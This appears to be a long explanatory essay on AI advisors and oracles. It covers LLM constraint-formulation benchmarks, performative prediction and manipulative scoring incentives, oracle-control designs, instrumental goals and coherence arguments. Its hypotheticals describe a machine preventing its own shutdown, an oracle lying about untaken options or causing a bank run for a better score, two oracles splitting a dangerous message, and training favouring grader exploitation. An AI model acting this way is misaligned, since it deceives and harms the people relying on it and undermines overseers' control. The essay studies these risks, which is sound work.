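The correction depends on somebody noticing the flaw. "Isolate zone 7" may mean nothing to a councillor who doesn't know that 2,000 people live there. Whether people detect bad plans in practice is a separate question. People can also correct only the flaws they can see in a plan. The council read the original 5.5 million plan and had no reason to object, even though the rule about household supply was already missing. Nobody would have noticed the gap until somebody added an option that exploited it. Freuder also notes that users may struggle to put their constraints into words, that their needs change, and that several users may want different things.

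### Whether many imperfect limits can be enough

In stories about genies, one person usually proposes a goal, another finds a loophole, the first adds a limit, and the second finds another loophole. If each limit makes the remaining harmful routes harder, this process is like debugging a program, where every correction leaves the system safer. Many readers instead conclude that adding limits is hopeless, which follows only if each new loophole is as easy to use as the last.

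On this view, a limit only has to make a harmful plan more expensive than an ordinary one, not impossible. Suppose the town must deliver drinking water by lorry to anyone it cuts off, at a cost of 6 million euros. Closing the valve now costs 6.1 million in total, so the solver goes back to the 5.5 million plan even though nobody banned the cut-off. Caps on the size of the goal, the budget and the time work in a similar way. A system that has to save 30 points within five years gains nothing by saving more, and has little time for a complicated scheme.

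The argument works best against the most extreme dangers. To take over a country, a machine would have to do many things that saving water never requires, such as defeating an army. Limits can target those steps with almost no effect on the ordinary work. Smaller harms are harder to prevent this way, because a plan can cut off a district's water in a single easy step.

Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that a good optimiser searches for whatever the limits failed to rule out. Suppose a hundred harmful plans would score better on the stated goal than the best acceptable one, and each has a 1 per cent chance of satisfying the stated limits. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the solver will then recommend a harmful plan. A more capable search considers more plans, so it tends to find more of these harmful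 ones. Who is right therefore depends on how many such plans exist for a given task, which probably varies a great deal between tasks.

Strict limits also reduce what a system can do. A five-year deadline would prevent the program from answering the question about the town's water in 2060. A literal rule against causing any death would block nearly every plan, because over several decades any large building project will probably contribute to somebody's death in an accident. If the rule applies only when the program is 90 per cent sure that someone will die, it allows a plan with an 89 per cent chance of killing someone. Imperfect limits can still help an advisor by removing most of the bad plans, which leaves people with fewer to catch.

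### How well language models write the limits down

A large language model isn't much like a literal-minded genie, because it has learned from human writing that people expect water from their taps. It would probably object to a plan that cut off a district's water, even if nobody had told it to. But if it passes the problem to a solver, the solver receives only the constraints that the model writes down. Researchers have therefore tested whether the formal version of a plain-language request includes everything in the original.

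One of the main test collections is CP-Bench, the set of 101 problems that Szeider used after clarifying many of the descriptions. Its creators have since corrected it and expanded it to 164 problems. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) tested seven language models on these. The best result on a first attempt was 75 per cent. GPT-5.1 reached 91 per cent when it wrote ten versions of the program for each problem, chose the most common solution and then checked its own work up to ten times. Of the 15 remaining failures, 13 were programs that ran properly but misrepresented the problem.

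A wrong constraint model can also give correct answers. For 23 of the problems, Michailidis and colleagues had several sets of data and showed the language models only one. GPT-5.1 solved 78 per cent of these problems with the data it had seen, but only 61 per cent when tested on every set. Some of its programs contained errors that the first set didn't expose, much as the town's four-row table didn't expose the missing rule about household supply.

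Better tools for fixing programs don't necessarily correct the way the problem is formulated. When Michailidis and colleagues had the model Kimi K2 check its own work once, the number of programs that crashed or broke in some other obvious way fell from 37 to 16, but the number that ran and gave a wrong answer, or none, rose from 17 to 31. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) calls such cases "silent formulation failures" and reports that error messages from the solver help with only 21 to 31 per cent of all failures.

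Omitted constraints are a large part of the problem. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested three language models on 100 problems with 4,577 sets of data. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct on 72 per cent of them. It often ran out of time, and about one in nine of the answers it did return was wrong. In 38 per cent of the 750 wrong answers the researchers examined from all three models, the language model had dropped one or two requirements from a long description. The solver found the best answer to the incomplete problem and reported it as optimal, so nothing prompted the language model to recheck its work.

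A further 36 per cent came from unclear instructions about how to write out the answer, which is partly a fault of the test. In 16 per cent, the language model wrongly treated the problem as a more famous one. For example, one task asked for the cheapest shopping trip and allowed the shopper to skip cities, but two of the models added a requirement to visit every city, as in the travelling salesman problem.

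Other studies find broadly similar patterns, though they classify errors differently. In *FrontierOR* (2026), wrong or missing constraints made up 39 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.6, which typically left out the capacity of a vehicle or machine. For two other strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, programming mistakes were the most common error. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37 per cent of errors on one set of problems and 20 per cent on another to missing constraints. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such errors, has a separate category for implicit constraints, such as a company policy that the formal model should include.

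Automatic checks can find some of these gaps. One method in the survey, ReLoop, changes a number in a constraint and checks whether the answer changes. If the town's budget falls from 8 million to 5 million, no acceptable plan is left, so a program that still recommends spending 5.5 million must be missing the budget constraint. With this method, the share of correct formulations by Claude Opus rose from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent on a difficult set of problems. The change has to be large enough to affect the answer of a correct program. Reducing the budget to 7 million would leave the answer the same with or without the constraint.

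Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare the mathematical model and the program that a language model writes for the same problem. Their system searches for a decision that one allows and the other forbids. If the mathematics banned cut-offs and the program omitted the ban, the system would return the closed valve as a mismatch. Over 3,034 problems, repairs based on this method raised the share of matching pairs from 43 to 88 per cent. But only 40 per cent of the final outputs both matched and gave the correct answer, up from 25 per cent. The mathematics and the program can match because both omit the same requirement. The system can also check them against the original request, but only for requirements it has translated into formal terms, and no such check can find a limit that the user never mentioned.

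*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing that situation. Eleven language models each received the client's original, incomplete brief for 31 tasks from paid projects in ten industries. The models could question a simulated client that had the facts of the business but gave no help with the mathematics. Grok 4.6 did best, producing plans that met every requirement in 88 per cent of attempts, while the weakest model did so in 45 per cent. Valid plans averaged between 97 and 101 per cent of the quality that human experts had achieved for the real clients. The models optimised about as well as the experts, and fell short mainly because some of their plans broke a requirement.

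The models also asked most of their questions too early to benefit from seeing a plan. Each model asked between 87 and 98 per cent of its questions before writing any code for the solver, and those early questions led to a confirmed fix in 11 to 37 per cent of cases. For one model, 71 per cent of the questions it asked led to a confirmed fix when it had a complete draft that had not yet passed its own checks. The simulated clients could only answer questions, whereas the council could look at a draft plan and object to something that nobody had thought to ask about.

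## How the rule for choosing answers can push on the world

The council's solver ranks plans by cost, and its calculation doesn't depend on what the council does after reading the answer. The designers of an advisor that answers open questions also have to give it a rule for choosing what to tell people. It could pick the answer most likely to prove accurate, the one that leads to the best outcome, or the one that users will rate most highly. Any of these rules can favour a harmful answer if it takes account of how people will react to each answer.

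### Three rules and one patient

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky quoted a commenter's example of a patient who asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The death makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

That answer is accurate, and it also achieves the outcome as the patient stated it. Invented figures show how the rules differ once the goal is survival. Suppose surgery saves 70 per cent of the patients who have it, and 20 per cent of the others recover without it. Half the patients accept surgery after an honest account of it, and 90 per cent accept it after an exaggerated one. Patients who hear that vitamins will cure them skip surgery. Patients who hear that they are almost certain to die give up, and nearly all of them die.

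| Answer | Stated chance of survival | Real chance after reading | Expected squared error | Patient's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account of surgery | 45% | 45% | 0.25 | 6 out of 10 |
| Exaggerated account of surgery | 95% | 65% | 0.32 | 7 out of 10 |
| "Vitamins will cure you" | 95% | 20% | 0.72 | 9 out of 10 |
| "You are almost certain to die" | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 1 out of 10 |

Expected squared error is a common measure of accuracy. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is the square of the difference between that number and the stated chance, and the expected squared error is the average of this over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

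None of the three rules ranks the honest account first. Choosing by accuracy selects the message that kills the patient. Choosing by survival selects the exaggeration, which saves more lives but frightens or flatters people into an operation that some would have refused. Choosing by approval selects the vitamins, and this rule grows more dangerous as systems get better at persuasion, a skill researchers have measured in experiments.

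A ban on false answers would remove the exaggeration and the vitamins but not the last answer, because patients who hear that their chance is 1 per cent give up, which makes the figure correct.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, and focuses on cases where the prediction changes the outcome it is about. Some forecasts help cause what they predict, while others prevent it, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads.

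Suppose an oracle publishes the chance of a run on a bank, in which so many depositors withdraw their money that the bank cannot pay them. If the published figure is below 50 per cent, few people react and the real chance is 10 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, depositors rush to withdraw and the real chance is 99 per cent. Only two forecasts are correct once people have read them, 10 per cent and 99 per cent. If the oracle publishes 30 per cent, for example, the real chance is 10 per cent.

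Forecasters usually receive their scores under a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports their real belief. Squared error is one such rule. If f is the forecast and q is the real chance, the expected squared error is:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when the forecast is honest. The second measures the event's uncertainty and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. A weather forecaster cannot change q and so does best by setting f equal to q, but the bank oracle can change q by choosing f. Its expected error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it publishes 10 per cent, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 if it publishes 99 per cent. An oracle that picks the forecast with the lowest expected error will therefore publish 99 per cent and cause the run.

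The rule favours the run because a run is more predictable, regardless of the damage it does. If a reassuring forecast could cut the chance of a run to 0.5 per cent, its expected error would be about 0.005, and the same oracle would give that forecast instead. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one, and that all strictly proper rules, those under which only honesty earns the best score, share this bias towards predictable outcomes.

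In this simple case, the best-scoring forecast is at least honest. That is unusual, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version of the bank run, the real chance rises smoothly with the forecast, and the correct forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Of these, 10 and 90 tie for the lowest expected squared error, at 0.09. But if the oracle announces that a run is certain, the real chance is 94.6 per cent under their formula and the expected error falls to 0.054, so the oracle scores better by exaggerating the risk.

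Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule, and that under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found rules that keep the oracle as close to honesty as the designer wants, if there is a known limit on how sharply the real chance responds to the forecast. These rules have to penalize the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would make them hard to train with. They can also still give the oracle a reason to pick one correct forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the oracle as close to honesty as the designer wants, even with such a limit.

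### Accurate forecasts that do harm without seeking a score

These results concern a system that compares forecasts by the scores they would earn after people have reacted. A forecaster that never makes this comparison can still cause a bank run. Suppose the bank oracle's developers retrain it to match the latest results. If its first forecast is 60 per cent, the real chance becomes 99 per cent, the developers correct the forecast to 99, and it stays there. If its first forecast is 30 per cent, it settles at 10. Whether the bank survives therefore depends on the first forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts and give the system no reason to prefer one honest forecast over another.

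Social scientists worried about this long before anyone could build an oracle. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts could not in general be accurate because people would react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that self-consistent forecasts exist. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people react, meaning that, for example, events forecast at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time.

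Calibration doesn't make the forecasts useful, though. In Perdomo's example, the real chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50 per cent than the forecast. If the forecast is 0, the chance is 1 per cent and the expected squared error is only 0.01. But the forecast is still slightly wrong, and if its developers keep correcting it, it climbs to 1 per cent, then 2, and eventually hovers around 50. By then it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the corrections have made a nearly certain outcome unpredictable, and the expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

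Medicine has a more practical version of the problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer terminal cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict who will live for six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped most. They die even sooner as a result, and the model becomes even better at separating patients who live for six months from those who don't.

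The hospital in this story is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models of this kind in simulations with ordinary-sized treatment effects. A rise in the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients can accompany either benefit or harm, depending on whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for their simple setting, that a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start acting on it has made no difference to patients. Hospitals that monitor only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one.

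Such a mistake can also keep people from discovering it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that denies patients a machine that oxygenates their blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. Suppose this excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines later improve enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives the treatment.

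All of this depends on how much people respond to forecasts, and the evidence on AI forecasts is mixed. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran experiments with 1,305 people. Participants could take one box, which held either three dollars or nothing, or take both that box and a second one with a guaranteed dollar. They were told that an AI had predicted their choice and that the first box held money only if the AI had predicted they would leave the guaranteed dollar, though no AI had made any prediction. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the first study, 41 per cent left the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had determined what was in the first box.

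In a later study, participants played five rounds and the "AI" made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from the group in which the AI always predicted people would take both boxes. The first box was always empty for that group, so participants may simply have learned that leaving the dollar earned them nothing. The first result is better evidence that a supposed prediction changes behaviour.

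*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for such influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The community's forecasts tended to move towards language models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation disappeared after the researchers accounted for people and models both moving towards the truth. But Metaculus users are skilled, and were more accurate than the best model in the study, so they had little reason to copy it. Ordinary depositors might react differently to a forecast about their own bank.

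### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs that would stop an oracle from gaining anything by manipulating its readers. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it and earn it the maximum reward.

A counterfactual oracle writes an answer, and a chance event then determines whether people can read it. Usually the machine shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic judge later scores its accuracy against what happened in the world. The reward is I × S, where S is the score under a proper scoring rule and I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody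 reads its answer, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads it.

Suppose the chance of a run is 15 per cent when nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 15 per cent. In most cases people then read the forecast, and because it is below 50 per cent, the real chance falls to 10 per cent. The published forecast is now 5 percentage points too high, and its expected squared error is 0.0925, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10 per cent. This loss of accuracy is small compared with the benefit of removing the incentive to cause a run.

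The drawback can be much greater. If the chance of a bank run without a forecast were 60 per cent, the oracle would forecast 60 per cent, and publishing that forecast would raise the real chance to 99 per cent. The design removes any reward for causing the run, but depositors still read the forecast and react to it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the loss of accuracy with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, so its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

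This inaccuracy is useful for warnings. Health officials who ask about an epidemic want to know what will happen if nobody acts on a warning, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the machine uses for planning. People would then never have to go without a real answer, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represents a world without the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that its proposed "Scientist AI" could forecast as if it did not exist.

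The original design works only for questions that an automatic judge can settle. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer stays hidden, or there will be nothing to score. The judge must also be hard to manipulate. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. The design also hides answers only rarely. If it hides one in a hundred, a thousand questions produce only about ten scores to learn from.

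### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe to read. An oracle that must pick from a list of 32 companies, for instance, can't write a message that persuades someone to release it. People read every answer, so the oracle can learn from every question. It can also handle questions whose answers are hard to judge. To find the most promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then score the oracle on how much better its choice did.

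Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent the bank run. Suppose the only permitted answers are "run" and "no run", and depositors treat them like high and low forecasts. "Run" proves correct 99 per cent of the time and "no run" 90 per cent, so an oracle that maximises its chance of being right still answers "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended the design for questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best, and warned against using it where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

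Several short answers can also combine into a long one. Identifying one of 1,024 possible answers takes ten binary digits, and people might ask two oracles for five digits each. If nobody can check the first half without the second, both oracles earn their reward together and could each contribute half of a dangerous message. For the same reason, each oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, and people must finish scoring one answer before they ask for another.

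### Steering people towards easy questions

Another approach is to forecast the result of each possible action and let people choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified epidemic to show why this helps. If the forecast is above 50 per cent, officials impose social distancing and cases stay low. Otherwise they do nothing and cases soar, so no single forecast can be correct. But whatever the officials choose, the oracle can correctly say that cases will soar without distancing and stay low with it.

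Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if they affect the outcome solely through the chosen action. For example, a regulator might ask how likely a bank run is with and without a government guarantee of deposits. If depositors also read the forecast, it may lead them to withdraw their money whatever the regulator does.

Even where this condition holds, the oracle may gain by lying about the options that people will not choose. Suppose a town council can either look for leaks or run an advertising campaign to meet its water target. Looking for leaks has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the campaign has a 25 per cent chance. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, the council looks for leaks, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports the campaign's chance honestly but says that looking for leaks has only a 20 per cent chance, the council runs the campaign,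 and the expected error falls to 0.19. The oracle scores better because the campaign's failure is easier to predict, and the council never finds out that the figure for leaks was false. The numbers come from a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which Boeken and colleagues adapt.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. They offer two ways around it. The council could reward the oracle mainly for success, with 1 point if the town meets its target and 0 otherwise. The oracle then earns an average of 0.5 for honesty and 0.25 for the lie. The council can add a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus must always be smaller than the 0.25 gap so that the oracle never gains by steering the council to the worse option. However, rewarding success requires a correct measure of what the council wants, which is the same difficulty that arises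 in stating goals.

The alternative is to estimate how uncertain the event was and subtract that from the oracle's error, leaving only the part due to a wrong forecast. Honest forecasts of 50 and 25 per cent then score equally well, as would 10 and 99 per cent in the bank example. The estimate needs at least two results for each action that people take. A website that makes thousands of similar forecasts can collect these, but a town with one ageing water system or a country with one banking crisis cannot. The method also doesn't punish lies about actions that nobody takes, but only removes the reward for them.

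Hudson's solution is to ask two oracles and score each on how much more accurate it is than the other. Steering the council towards an easier question now helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. Suppose both say that looking for leaks has a 20 per cent chance of success, when the true chance is 50. Either can do better by changing its answer to 50. If the council believes the more favourable forecast for each option, it will then look for leaks, and the honest oracle's expected error will be 0.25, against 0.34 for the other. Hudson proved that honesty about the best option is the only stable result, assuming that both oracles know the true chances. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition produces that result, so designers are unlikely to get honesty by accident.

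Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way for accuracy became better at forecasting the actions that a simulated user chose, but worse at forecasting actions overall. The user's results stopped improving early. Networks trained against a rival, or against a copy of themselves, did not learn to steer the user, and this training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. Hudson deliberately let the training adjust each network according to its effect on the user's choice, so the experiments show what happens when a system has this incentive but don't show how often training would create it.

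### When a real forecaster would have this incentive

Developers usually train forecasters in a way that doesn't reward them for influencing events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events that had already happened, so nothing the model said could change the results. They hid everything published after each forecast's date. Training with each of five proper scoring rules reduced the model's squared error on 965 new questions, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Training on squared error produced the lowest squared error, and training on a logarithmic score produced the best calibration, even though both rules reward the same honest answer.

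Influence can also make it harder to learn from a system's record after release. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users make its forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the forecasts look accurate in the developers' data but fail in the wider population.

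Hudson lists several ways a forecaster could come to seek influence without anyone intending it. It might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either because developers built it to or because it learned to. Developers or customers might keep whichever versions have the best records, and those could be the versions that make self-fulfilling forecasts. Future developers might also replace today's training methods with ones that do reward influence.

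The remaining possibility is a system trained entirely on past events, like the one Turtel and colleagues studied. During training, a system that has learned to report what it expects would give the same forecasts as one that has learned to get the best score. The two would behave differently only after release, once depositors were reading their forecasts.

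## Whether training gives an answering system goals nobody asked for

Developers who train a system choose what to score but don't design the procedure it learns. The same training could therefore produce an honest forecaster or a system that seeks a high score. Developers can't check for an unplanned aim by reading the code, as a programmer could with the town's water solver, so they mostly have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour.

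### Learning to predict and learning from reward

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes the stages in which developers train a language model. The model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of web text. It then trains on higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results.

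In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in existing text. Suppose a text reads "the council voted to repair the pipes", and the model is given everything except the last word. If it gives "pipes" a 20 per cent chance, its penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training adjusts the model to make "pipes" more likely, and at 40 per cent the penalty falls to about 0.92. The text was written before training, so the model's output cannot change it.

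In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers instead of comparing them with a finished text. The model might write four water plans, which the grader scores at 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. In one common method, training makes the first plan more likely because it beat the average of 0.6, makes the last one less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before. Developers can therefore train a model to write better plans than they could write themselves, as long as they can recognise a good one. But if the first plan scored 0.9 because it didn't mention that 2,000 people would lose their water, and the grader missed this, training strengthens whatever produced the omission.

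Developers can train both advisors and agents by prediction or by reinforcement learning. They can reward a chatbot for each answer it gives, and they can train an agent to predict what a skilled worker would do next. Most modern systems get a great deal of both kinds of training. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than the original training on text, and developers run it across about a million practice environments. For the model Beam, the original training used 6,144 chips for less than four weeks. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks, which is more than 1.7 times as much chip time.

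### Why one goal could bring others with it

Much of the worry about unplanned goals concerns instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. Suppose a machine has the goal of keeping the town's water use low for twenty years. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, a 40 per cent chance if the council switches it off, and an even chance of being switched off. Its overall chance of success is 65 per cent, which it can raise to 90 per cent by preventing anyone from switching it off. A machine with the goal of wasting as much of the town's water as possible could have the same figures, and so the same reason to keep running. Money and computing power would also help both machines.

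In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the "Problem of Power-Seeking", an argument developed by Omohundro and Bostrom. In their summary, advanced systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. The argument has to assume, among other things, that the systems have goals.

Skill at planning doesn't obviously give an answering system goals of its own. A good plan for a town's water supply in 2060 might tell the council to borrow money, buy land upstream and keep voters' support. Any competent planner would include these instrumental steps, but they serve the council's goal rather than one of the planner's, and the council would carry them out.

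Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that the ability to solve long tasks can't be neatly separated from wanting. He answers the objection that a person can think up a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it by saying that the original question was whether one can do such things "without wanting anything at all". A planner that spends weeks on the water problem has to notice dead ends, go back, and look for missing data, and behaviour like that has a target. This seems right about persistence, but the target may just be a finished plan, and a machine that wants only to finish the plan has little reason to keep running for another twenty years. Soares also accepted that the language models of the time didn't seem to have preferences that stayed coherent over time, unless somebody put them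 inside a program or prompt designed to produce such preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Another argument for expecting an intelligent system to have goals is based on consistency. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, the trader pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, and ends up with an apple again and three pence less. So-called coherence arguments show that an agent can avoid all such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A superintelligent machine would presumably avoid them, so many people concluded that it would pursue a goal and seek power and survival as a means to it.

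Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the middle step carries almost no information, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be a complete history of what a system observes and does. Then define:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the system would in fact take at that point

U(h) = 0 otherwise

Any behaviour maximises some function, because a function can be defined to give the highest score to whatever the system does. For example, a trader who keeps trading in circles maximises a function that gives 1 to trading in circles. A commenter on Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) extended the point to trousers, screwdrivers and saucepans. Karnofsky had made a similar remark about map programs in 2012.

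The water solver maximises U by printing its plan. If somebody then unplugs it, its score is still 1, because an unplugged solver takes no wrong actions. So it counts as a perfect utility maximiser, yet has no reason to protect its power supply. AI Impacts summarises this result in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* by saying that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

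The argument for dangerous goals therefore needs two premises that consistency alone doesn't establish. The system's goals must concern outcomes in the world, such as the level of the reservoir in 2060, and not just which actions it takes, and those outcomes must be far enough ahead for power to be useful. If both conditions hold, the calculation about being switched off applies.

Critics of Shah mostly accept the logic but dispute how much it settles. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker link, arguing that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.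 This push should be strongest in a system that already has conflicting preferences about outcomes. A system with no preferences about outcomes has no such conflict to remove, but if an advisor favours saving water in some answers and low bills in others, removing the conflict would make it steer more consistently towards one mixture of the two.

Shah thought a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default because such systems would be economically efficient. He wanted researchers to look for alternatives. One commenter replied that goal-directed agents provide this efficiency "for free", so competition might turn any alternative into something close to a goal-directed agent. Shah answered that a chance of catastrophe also makes a system less efficient, though he admitted that builders might underestimate that chance or race ahead anyway.

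### Drexler on what training selects for

The missing premise could also come from training, if training favours systems that care about outcomes. Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that training doesn't favour such systems by default. An animal that dies before it can reproduce passes on no genes, so every mental ability in animals exists because it served survival and reproduction. Training keeps the parameter values that do best on the tasks, and developers keep the designs and data that lead to useful systems. A model doesn't score better by lasting longer. Often no single system exists that could last, because companies run many copies at once, update them together, and combine several models for one job.

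Drexler says this process produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He points out that Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that many people who repeat the claim leave out this condition. Language models can reason about survival, and even act as if they valued it, because they have learned from the writing of people who do value it. Drexler regards this reasoning and behaviour as learned patterns that particular contexts trigger, and expects them to be easier to change than a drive that organises the whole system.

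He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. So his main fear is that systems selected for pleasing people may become very good at giving them what they seem to want, while weakening their judgment and their control over their own lives. The advisor that promises patients a cure from vitamins would be a small example.

Drexler's argument works well against the idea that intelligence brings a will to live, but it is weaker against goals that training does reward. He partly concedes this in a note that lists reinforcement learning among several ways a system could come to pursue goals or protect itself. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers can change. In the same note, he warns against reading too much into rewards. A system trained to win a game, he writes, isn't trained to "want" to play it often,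 or at all. The reward is an adjustment that the training program makes after the game, and a system can improve through thousands of these adjustments without representing them in any way.

### How reward could favour thinking about the grader

A system can get high scores without any concept of a score. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes training as acting on many separate patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that grabs any rubbish near the centre of its view. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the pattern, and the robot cleans well without representing the reward.

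Working out what the grader will check, and then supplying it, is also a pattern. The simplest mathematical model of selection shows when it would spread. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts use this pattern, and those attempts score d higher on average than the rest. Each round of training then changes p by about:

p × (1 − p) × d

The pattern spreads slowly while it is rare and much faster once it is common. If d is 0.1, a round raises p by about 0.1 percentage points when p is 1 per cent, and by 2.5 points when p is 50 per cent.

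If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that thinks about the grader scores no better than one that just does the task well. In that case d is zero, and training neither spreads nor removes the pattern. If the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, d is positive. For example, a grader of water plans can overlook an omission, and a model that anticipates this can score higher. By contrast, a model trained to predict finished text gains nothing by modelling a grader's preferences, because its score depends only on the text.

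The starting value of p also matters, and earlier training sets it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" effects, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that a system already has. Training on text in which people scheme to pass exams could therefore create a tendency that reinforcement learning later amplifies, even though the prediction stage never rewarded scheming.

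Task variety may have a larger effect. Suppose developers spread 1,000 exercises evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works only for timetables gets practice in at most 10 exercises, but considering what the grader will reward can help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this reasoning, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

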